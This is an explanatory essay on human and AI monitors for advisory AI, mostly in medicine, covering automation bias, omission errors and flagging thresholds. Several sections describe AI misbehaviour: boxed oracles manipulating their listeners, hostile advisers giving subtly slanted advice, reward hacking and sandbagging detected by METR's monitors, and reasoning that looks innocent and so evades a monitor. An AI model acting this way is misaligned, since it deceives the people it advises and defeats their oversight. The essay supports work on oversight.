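# Human and AI monitors for an advisory AI: reliability and cost

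## What it means to monitor an AI that gives advice

An advisory AI recommends a course of action and leaves someone else to carry it out. Medicine has adopted such systems quickly. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use large language models to support clinical decisions. Monitoring an advisory AI means checking its recommendations and flagging or blocking the harmful ones. People or other AI systems can do this, and many organisations will want some of both, since each kind of monitor misses some errors and costs money.

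### Adviser, decision-maker and monitor

The adviser is the AI system that produces a recommendation. The decision-maker is the person or body that receives the recommendation and decides whether to act on it. The monitor checks the recommendation and can flag or stop it. A monitor may be a person or an AI. An AI monitor is usually a language model that receives written criteria and returns a verdict or a score.

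In practice one person often fills two of these roles. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) describes an arrangement common in high-stakes work, in which an expert forms a judgement, the AI then gives its advice, and the expert makes the decision. Nobody else needs to look at the advice. The paper's example is ClearRead Xray, a product that offers radiologists a diagnosis after they have read the image themselves.

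Suppose a family doctor asks an AI how to treat a patient, and the AI recommends a drug but leaves out a blood test that should come first. In one clinic, a pharmacist checks every recommendation against the patient's record before it reaches the doctor. The pharmacist did not write the question and can hold the advice back. In a second clinic, the doctor is the only monitor. That doctor asked because they were unsure, so they may not know enough to notice the missing test. They also check the advice and decide whether to follow it in a single step, so if they follow it, nothing on file shows whether they examined it first.

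The doctor's own wording also affects the advice. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports a test that put harmful next steps into the clinician's reasoning and measured how much models copied them. Models copied them to a degree that varied with the model and the severity of the harm. Keeping only the steps that appeared in most of a model's answers reduced the copying, and for 10 of the 21 models it would have removed every copied step in the most severe category, death. Without such a filter, a doctor who half believes in a wrong treatment may get it back as advice and mistake that for confirmation.

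A decision-maker's rejection of advice also differs from a monitor's flag. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that advice can improve a judgement only when it contradicts that judgement, and that people handle contradiction badly, both accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. In a randomised study of 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that the chat transcripts contained many appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their plans. A hospital that counted rejected recommendations would therefore learn little about how many harmful ones its doctors had caught.

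US law relies on the decision-maker as monitor. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the definition of a medical device, as the US Food and Drug Administration notes in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software should let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations and not rely primarily on them. Professionals may not actually do that review because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves.

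### The oracle proposals

Before there were AI products that gave advice, writers on the risks of advanced AI discussed, mostly in the abstract, a superintelligent system that would only answer questions. Much of that discussion took place on the forum LessWrong, whose entry *Oracle AI* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. The idea is attractive because a system with no means of acting looks harmless.

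Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote in the 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness* that "human beings are not secure systems". A machine that can only talk can still act through the people who listen to it. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the possible controls at length in their 2012 article *Thinking inside the box*. Armstrong's shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, lists the human weaknesses that remain after engineers have confined the machine: traps, social engineering, "or simply becoming dependent" on it.

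The evidence for manipulation was thin at the time. Armstrong cites five informal role-playing games between humans, in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade the other player to release him. He succeeded in three, although the other player stood to gain $10 by refusing. The worry about dependence fits present systems better and does not require the AI to be cunning. An adviser can become so useful that nobody dares to switch it off, whatever it does.

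Armstrong's paper also proposes an early monitoring scheme. People would give the oracle only questions they could solve themselves with enough time, then check perhaps a thousand of its answers exhaustively. They would pick those answers at random after the oracle had replied, because an oracle that could guess which questions were tests might answer them differently. Armstrong also suggested putting the same question to several different oracles, an approach Eric Drexler has also defended. Its success depends on whether the oracles would collude.

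### Why advice is hard to check

A recommendation is a claim about what will happen if someone follows it, often months later, and usually a claim that this will go better than the alternatives. A monitor therefore can't check it just by redoing the work, as they could with a sum.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a problem with rewarding an oracle for accurate answers, and a monitor faces much the same problem. Nobody can score an answer about whether a treatment will work unless somebody gives the treatment. If the doctor declines, the patient's later course is evidence about a different choice. Even when someone follows the advice, the outcome alone doesn't show how good the advice was. In their example, a funder asks which of several research projects is most likely to succeed and pays for the one the oracle names, but then has no other project to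 compare it with. They suggest also funding a project drawn at random from the list and judging the advice by the difference in results. The medical equivalent is a randomised trial, which no hospital can run for each recommendation.

Advice can also change the result it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw a prediction, the company earned a fixed amount. When the public saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit, so a company with a fixed amount of 6 and a published prediction of 6 earned 7.8. The network learned only from cases where the prediction was hidden, and its error fell to zero on those cases but persisted on the published ones. A monitor that compared published predictions with actual profits would have judged the network inaccurate, although it had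 learned to predict profits when the prediction was hidden, as it was trained to do.

Probably the most important difficulty in daily use is that an answer can mislead by what it leaves out, even when every sentence in it is true. The doctor's AI in the example above recommended a suitable drug, but it caused harm by not mentioning the test.

Most of the measured errors are omissions of this kind. Wu and colleagues built their benchmark, NOHARM, from 100 real consultations in which a physician had written to a specialist for advice. The AI systems in their main analysis gave answers with potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Strict marking may account for some of that share, because the automated grader often marked a step as missing when the answer implied it but did not state it. *IatroBench*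 (2026), another benchmark, scored harm from omissions and harm from wrong recommendations separately and found a similar pattern. Across six models, mean omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while the score for wrong recommendations never exceeded 0.61. The main scorer for *IatroBench* was a language model, Claude Opus, and an Opus model also had the lowest omission score, so the ranking of the models warrants more caution than the overall pattern.

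Omissions are hard for a monitor to catch because a trusted but incomplete answer "looks identical to one that is comprehensive", as Wu and colleagues put it. The monitor has to work out independently what a full answer would contain to find the gap, which is most of the adviser's job. To do this for the benchmark's 100 cases, the team assembled 4,249 possible actions, and three physicians rated every one. That rated list, which a monitor of live advice doesn't have, made checking easy enough to automate. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (0.80 against 0.78 on kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance).

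### Honest error and slanted advice

Slanted advice, unlike the errors discussed so far, steers the decision towards an end that the decision-maker does not share. A developer might build in the slant, for instance to favour its own products, or training might produce it without anyone intending it.

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment in which a chess player receives advice from a program much stronger than either player. The program may have been trained to help the player win or to make the player lose, and the player knows only the probability of each. A hostile adviser cannot recommend obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening. It has to find moves that look good but that the opponent can exploit several moves later. Giving sound advice first would build trust, but too much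 of it might leave the player in a position strong enough to win without help. A friendly adviser can also have trouble persuading the player, because the best move can look strange to a human and a hostile adviser could offer the same reassurance.

The paper proposes a design but reports no games. Its reasoning carries over to monitoring, except that a chess game soon ends and shows who lost. An adviser makes honest errors where it is weak, regardless of who is checking, but slanted advice works best where the monitor is weak. A monitor's record against honest errors may therefore be weak evidence of how well it would catch slanted advice.

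A monitor looking at one recommendation can rarely tell a slant from an honest error, since a missing blood test looks the same either way. Over many cases, a slant should show up as errors that favour one outcome. This pattern is evidence of a slant but hardly proof, because honest errors can also lean in one direction, for example when the training data did.

A decision-maker can have good reason to follow advice that is probably bad, so compliance doesn't show that the advice is good. Miller and colleagues imagine a prize behind one of N doors and an adviser that knows which door it is. A player with no other information should follow the advice whenever the chance that the adviser is friendly exceeds 1/N. With ten doors and a 20% chance of a friendly adviser, following the advice doubles the player's chance of winning, from 10% to 20%, even though the adviser is probably hostile.

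### Hits, misses and false alarms

A hypothetical hospital group illustrates the standard measures. Its AI adviser issues 10,000 treatment recommendations a day, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, the share of recommendations that are harmful, is 1%.

The group employs a monitor with a hit rate of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the harmful recommendations. Its miss rate, the share of harmful recommendations that it lets through, is the remaining 10%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of sound recommendations that it wrongly flags, is 5%. One day's work looks like this:

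| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged recommendations that are in fact harmful. Here it is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. Roughly eleven of every thirteen flags are false alarms, from a monitor that sounds rather good. The reason is the base rate: sound recommendations outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group swamps a high success rate on the small one. In general,

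precision = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)).

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise precision to about 48%, though the monitor would catch no more harmful recommendations. Precision would also rise with the base rate, even if the false-alarm rate stayed the same. It would be 35% if 2.9% of recommendations were harmful, as with the best system in the NOHARM tests, and 85% at the worst system's 24.6%. Those tests used cases puzzling enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, so the share of harmful recommendations may plausibly be lower in a hospital's ordinary traffic.

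Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is close to useless here. The monitor in the table is right 95% of the time, but a monitor that passed everything unread would catch nothing and still be right 99% of the time.

The hospital also cannot fill in the whole table from its own records. Staff who review the 585 flags will learn the precision, but the 10 misses are among the 9,415 recommendations that passed, and a random sample of 1,000 of those would contain about one. Measuring a hit rate properly requires either extensive expert review or a set of cases in which the harmful items are already known.

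### Approving commands as a test case

Coding agents offer such cases. They write and run software on a user's behalf, and may have to ask for approval before running a command. As with advice, the agent proposes and someone else decides. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request was swapped for a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor running the study recorded whether the tester approved it. Because the researchers already knew the right answer, they could count how many of these commands the testers caught or missed, and could test an AI monitor on the same commands.

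Some of the errors such agents make in real use also look much like bad advice. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job might have belonged to someone else. The command was valid, so a monitor could find the error only by comparing the command with the user's request.

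The comparison is imperfect because the planted command was obviously dangerous, whereas much harmful medical advice is harmful for what it leaves out. The study's hit rates therefore probably overstate how well any monitor would catch harmful advice. However, the testers were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than a doctor with a patient. People may well also read a treatment recommendation with more care than a single command, since it is closer to a plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents for approval but only 3% of single commands.

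Blocking also has different consequences in the two settings. When Anthropic's monitor blocks a command, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user, but blocking a treatment recommendation can leave a patient untreated. When Wu and colleagues scored a policy of doing nothing on their consultations, it carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any AI system they tested.

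## Why human monitors miss errors, and what they catch

To stop a harmful recommendation, a human monitor has to notice a sign that something is wrong, work out what it means, decide to object, and have the power to act on the objection. Suppose the pharmacist from the earlier example reads the recommendation with the missing blood test. They have to notice that the patient's record contains no recent kidney result and remember that this drug can harm someone with weak kidneys. They then have to speak up, although the AI has been right all week and the doctor is waiting. Finally, they have to be allowed to hold the prescription. A failure at any of these steps lets the recommendation through, and the hospital's records will look much the same whichever step failed.

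### Where the checking breaks down

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied most of this process in people overseeing a coding agent. Thirty-six participants with at least basic Python skills each used the agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed a test in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the test but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned everyone that the test covered only basic functionality. As with advice, participants had to decide whether to accept finished work that looked right.

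One silent defect sat in a billing function that ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge. A participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see that the balance was not zero, or else find the fault by reading the code. The researchers recorded how far participants got in the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable outcome:

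| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---:|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Checked anything beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. They did some extra checking in all but six tasks, so laziness explains little of the shortfall. The largest group of misses came from 23 tasks where they reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its own code without saying what might be wrong with it. In five tasks they had output that showed the defect but did not see what it meant.

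Participants were usually confident even when they missed a defect. In 34 of 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator than confidence. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they caught and 5.8 on those they missed, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. The 39% catch rate is not a general rate for human monitors, because the share caught ranged from 8% for one task to 75% for another.

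Someone can also understand an error and not correct it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) isolated the decision to correct an error in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, published in PNAS Nexus. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, so the teachers had little to detect. The fair grade was 8 in one version and 2 in another. The researchers told teachers, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given the 5, and then asked them for their own grade.

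Teachers deferred more to an AI than to a colleague when a grade of 5 was too harsh, but not detectably more when it was too lenient. When the fair grade was 8, teachers' final grades were on average 1.4 points away from it if they believed a colleague had set the 5, and 1.6 points away if they believed an AI had. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the fair grade was 2, whom teachers believed had set the 5 made no detectable difference.

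Most of the shortfall also appeared under the human label, so the AI label made an existing problem somewhat worse. The paper attributes much of the extra deference to teachers' belief in the AI's competence. That explanation is weak because the researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, and the paper also reports that teachers rated AI graders as less able than human ones, whether the grade was harsh or lenient.

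The power to intervene depends more on the organisation than on the monitor. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat monitoring and intervening as separate activities, and argue that an overseer needs to understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. Badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. For example, a pharmacist may be able to comment on a prescription but not hold it. If a patient is then harmed, the hospital may send the pharmacist for retraining when it should have let pharmacists hold prescriptions.

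### Fading attention and rare errors

The classic evidence that attention fades comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War and published his main results in 1948. Observers watched a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that, though the later jumps were no harder to see.

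Rare errors are easier to miss, even for someone who has just started monitoring. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, probably because people who almost never find anything learn to stop searching sooner.

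Organisations have to deal with these two effects separately, because a break restores attention but doesn't make errors less rare. At the hypothetical hospital group's base rate of 1%, even a well-rested pharmacist who reads 200 recommendations a day will see only about two harmful ones. Both experiments used simple visual tasks, so their percentages won't transfer to reading medical advice, which also requires reasoning.

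Monitors probably catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work than in the newer experiments, because researchers plant errors far more often than a decent adviser would make them. People who keep running into mistakes have good reason to be suspicious. Four of the six tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues set contained a defect, and trials with clinicians commonly put errors in half the cases.

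Participants' suspicion may have worn off quickly in the coding study. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### Automation bias

Automation bias can affect even a monitor who is alert and looking in the right place. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this before advice from language models was common. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very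 experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so experience helped, but they still made the wrong rating more often than not when the suggestion was wrong.

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested the same thing with a language model in the summer of 2025. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the model's recommendations unaltered, and half received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis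 was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

The average covers all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the flawed advice did not lower scores on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice the average, or some 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

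The trial cannot show whether the physicians would have done better with no AI, because the comparison group had good AI advice. Part of the gap between the groups may exist because that advice helped the comparison group. Older studies with an unaided baseline found that bad advice can be worse than no advice. In one that the trade publication McKnight's Senior Living reported, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time unaided. A standard AI model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice also pushed accuracy below the baseline.

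Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors can tell from their patients' progress that an AI is wrong. In the experiment, 105 physicians decided which of 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease to treat with an experimental drug, and saw each result immediately. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered whatever the label.

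The physicians treated 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for "high" patients and 51 for "low" ones, when the right answer was 50 for both. Following the label may have left them with too little evidence against it. On average, a physician left only about three of the 30 "high" patients untreated, too few to learn how many would have recovered without the drug. They left about 13 of the "low" patients untreated, and their estimate for that group was nearly right. In a second experiment the drug had no effect on any patient, and the physicians failed to notice that too.

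Not every study finds uncritical acceptance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison was for systematic differences, so it could easily miss a doctor who accepted the occasional wrong suggestion.

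### Skill that fades without practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem at industrial plants in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the routine work and leave a human operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and the operator now has to do it with almost no practice at the routine work. Bainbridge also saw that the first generation of operators would hide the problem because they had learned the work by hand, while their successors would not have that experience.

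Rest can restore a monitor's attention, but not a lost skill. Losing skill especially hurts a monitor's ability to catch omissions. After five years of letting an AI list the tests, a doctor may no longer notice when one is missing.

The coding study supports half of the argument, that subject knowledge helps people catch errors. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so using them often doesn't seem to replace knowledge of the work.

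The evidence here for the other half, that relying on AI erodes the knowledge, is mostly self-reported. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on coding agents, surveyed 21 experienced users, and 12 of them said a leading concern was losing their own understanding of the code. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty". Nobody tested these people before and after they began relying on AI.

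### What people bring

Human monitors sometimes know things that nobody recorded. At the end of the experiment by Goulas and colleagues, teachers could add comments, and some listed what an AI grader would not know: a student had been ill, a teacher had been away so the class had never covered the material, a child came from an abusive home. One asked how to grade a girl who would be married off at 12 if the school held her back. Three quarters of the comments with reservations about AI grading were about such individual circumstances, and a quarter were about technical limits.

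The experiment did not test whether this knowledge leads to better grades, and discretion can allow favouritism as easily as compassion. Still, the same kind of knowledge could matter in medicine. The pharmacist may know that a patient lives two hours from the clinic and will never come in for weekly blood tests, so an otherwise suitable drug that requires them is wrong for this person.

People may also know what those affected want. In Anthropic's example, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The user knew which job that was and could have rejected the agent's choice immediately. Two patients with the same cancer may sensibly choose different treatments because one cares most about living longer and the other about staying at home. An AI adviser can take account of such facts and wishes once somebody tells it, so this human advantage will shrink as records improve, although somebody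 still has to realise that a fact such as the distance to the clinic is worth mentioning.

Institutions can also give human monitors the authority to refuse. A pharmacist, for example, can decline to dispense a drug and answer for that decision afterwards. Gaube and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act also requires people to oversee high-risk systems. Authority doesn't improve a monitor's judgement, so it is useful only if the monitor can tell when to use it.

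### When human checking helps and when it hurts

Human monitors can also make the opposite error and reject good advice. The largest body of evidence on this comes from Kenya, where Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. For about half of those in the trial, a language model checked their notes as they wrote and displayed a red alert when it classified something as incorrect or harmful. The officers could ignore the alerts.

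An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. The clinical officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's decision justified only 28.4% of the time. By that measure, the officers judged the advice poorly. Some may have had reasons they didn't record, such as a patient who could not pay for a test, and a panel working from documents would tend to undercount those. Across the whole trial, the rate of treatment failure within 14 days was 2.2% with the AI and 2.0% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference.

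The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with similar results, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. Physicians with the model scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who used it missed most of its advantage. Written cases favour the model because they contain all the relevant information, leaving doctors no private knowledge to add.

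People add a great deal where the AI is weaker. *AI assisted teams outperform AI led teams but not human only team* (2026), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, examined how well people and AI could check whether published research results were reproducible. The AI managed this on its own for 37% of the papers, and teams of people with AI help outperformed teams that the AI led. But the teams with AI help did not do measurably better than teams without it, and they detected fewer major errors.

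The value of a human check depends on what the person knows that the adviser doesn't, and on how good the adviser is. In a rough calculation from the older clinician study, an AI behaves like the standard model in most cases (a gain of 2.9 points) and like the biased model in the rest (a loss of 11.3). Clinicians using it would do worse than unaided ones once the biased cases passed about a fifth of the total. A better adviser would move that threshold. Clinicians also can't be counted on to adjust their reliance smoothly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance in ten of them. It also found clinicians who dismissed alerts, and some whose trust collapsed after they saw an AI make an error, even when it was performing within expected bounds.

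### Agent design and its remedies

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that human monitors miss errors largely because of how developers build and deploy AI agents. Developers measure success by speed and completed tasks, and leave users to supervise plans and actions that the agent produces faster than they can read. Users tire of approving requests and stop looking closely. They also do less of the underlying work themselves and lose the skill to judge it, as Bainbridge predicted.

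The paper also describes a feedback loop. Developers often train systems on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make users even less likely to check carefully. This could happen with an adviser as easily as with an agent if the developer counted accepted recommendations as successes.

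Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a long plan unfolds. This reply is weaker for an adviser, whose recommendation is closer to a document. They also respond to those who expect better alignment to make oversight unnecessary, arguing that nobody has yet shown alignment that reliable and that training on the preferences of worn-down users may reward the wrong things.

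Some of the proposed remedies deliberately slow users down, for instance by making them record their own view before they see the AI's. Others save attention for the decisions that need it, by grouping related actions for review and letting software check whatever doesn't require judgement. Managers could watch for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, or plant known errors to see whether the monitor catches them. The paper also recommends regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and a rule that nobody should oversee work they would benefit from approving.

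It is a position paper and tests none of these, but other researchers have tested some of them or something similar. In a 2021 study, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that forcing people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may dislike such systems. Mackworth found that half an hour's rest between half-hour watches prevented the decline in attention, but none of the trials above tested breaks for people reviewing AI advice.

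The evidence for training and explanations is less encouraging. The Pakistani physicians had 20 hours of training, and planted errors still worsened their performance. All of them were trained, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have done even worse without training. In the older clinician study, explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, which could easily be chance. Simple warnings may have some effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were warned reported noticing errors in the AI's output, compared with 81.6% of the rest, though the two groups gave similar estimates of how often it was wrong.

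The coding study gives some support for measuring how long reviews take, because people spent less time on the defects they missed. The same researchers also collected eye movements and heart measurements, but these gave no reliable sign that someone had missed a defect. Planted errors can measure how well a monitor is doing, as they did in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, but their effect on later vigilance is uncertain. Participants in the coding study saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for some of that rise.

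Flagging doubtful recommendations is the remedy tested most directly on medical advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six cases to 72 physicians with AI training. Each case came with an optional recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Everyone in that group saw both cues, so the trial doesn't show which helped. Three other language models produced the ratings, so these physicians were relying on AI monitors to decide when to distrust the advice.

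## How AI monitors work and where they fail

In a typical AI monitor, a program sends each recommendation to a language model, together with background material and written criteria for what counts as harmful. The model returns a score, often with a reason, and a rule chosen in advance turns the score into a flag or a pass. People choose the material, the criteria and the rule, and those choices can cause the monitor to miss an error even when the model is good.

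### From recommendation to flag

METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, published a simple monitor of this kind along with MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks. A program cuts each transcript into chunks and repeats the first five messages in every chunk, so that each one includes the task. The monitor then scores one kind of misbehaviour from 0 to 10 and gives a reason. METR looked mainly for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately performs below its ability.

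A hospital could use a similar procedure on the recommendation with the missing blood test. The monitor would receive the recommendation, the patient's record, and criteria that cover omitting a necessary test. If it returned a score of 6, the hospital would need a rule for whether that score delays the prescription.

Lowering that threshold catches more harmful recommendations and also flags more sound ones. The figures below are for an invented monitor at the hypothetical hospital group, where 100 of the 10,000 daily recommendations are harmful:

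| Scores that trigger a flag | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Sound, wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 or more | 70 | 30 | 99 |
| 5 or more | 90 | 10 | 495 |
| 2 or more | 97 | 3 | 1,980 |

Lowering the threshold from 5 to 2 catches seven more harmful recommendations and adds 1,485 false alarms, or about 212 for each extra catch. That might be worthwhile if the seven patients would have died and a false alarm takes a minute to dismiss, but not if each false alarm delays someone's treatment by a day.

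A hit rate is hard to interpret without the matching false-alarm rate. METR reports hit rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is about what its staff could review during an evaluation. It also reports the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad transcript above a randomly chosen good one, which doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. Guessing would give 0.5, and METR's best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

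Adjusting the threshold works only if the scores are spread out. METR found that its monitors rarely gave scores other than 0 or 10. If nearly every score is 0 or 10, moving the threshold from 7 to 3 changes almost nothing, and a hospital that wants fewer misses will have to change the monitor's model or instructions.

### What to show the monitor

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how much a monitor's performance depends on what it is shown. In one example, a user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to answer. A monitor shown only this reply found nothing wrong in three separate attempts, since declining to guess looks like good practice. When it also had the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square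 foot.

The missing blood test is the same sort of error, because only the patient's record reveals it.

A more expensive model does little to make up for missing information. Kumar and colleagues tested three monitors on claims that people had checked against source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed claims a monitor flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The monitors scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source documents and 0.775 to 0.795 with them, although the more expensive models cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Seeing the source mainly helped monitors catch flawed claims, while stating the requirements an answer had to meet did more to reduce false alarms.

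Giving a monitor more material doesn't always help. A monitor shown only the most relevant 11% of a source kept 98% of its hit rate, while mixing the source with ten irrelevant documents lowered the hit rate by 2 to 5 percentage points. Adding a reference answer helped on questions with a single right answer, but when the monitor checked summaries of news articles, adding a good reference summary to the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article.

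In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering in Korean, the AI judge treated the official answer as the gold standard, so it often marked down answers for being more specific. A hospital may have a similar problem if it gives its monitor a standard treatment plan to compare against. Most patients could reasonably receive more than one plan, and the monitor may flag every sound departure from the standard one.

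Missing material does more damage when the adviser revises its answers in response to the monitor. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, a model initially satisfied 84% of the explicit constraints it was given. This fell to 70% after feedback from a monitor that couldn't see the task, but rose to 87% when the model was told only to revise. Few real monitors would be that badly informed, but one that saw the user's request without the constraints did nearly as much damage. Most of the researchers' numerical predictions from theory failed, so the measurements are more reliable than the theory. None of the tests used medical advice.

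A monitor can also read the adviser's reasoning, because many current models write out their working before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs, and *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that frontier models can generally, though not perfectly, be monitored this way. When METR hid the reasoning from its monitors, the monitors caught reward hacking about as well as before but were worse at catching sandbagging, where an agent underperforms on purpose. Sandbagging may just look like weakness, whereas reward hacking usually leaves visible signs in the agent's code.

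Harmful omissions in advice are probably like sandbagging in this respect, since the reasoning might be the only evidence of whether the adviser forgot the blood test or chose to leave it out. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that a monitor that relies on the reasoning can also fail when the reasoning looks innocent.

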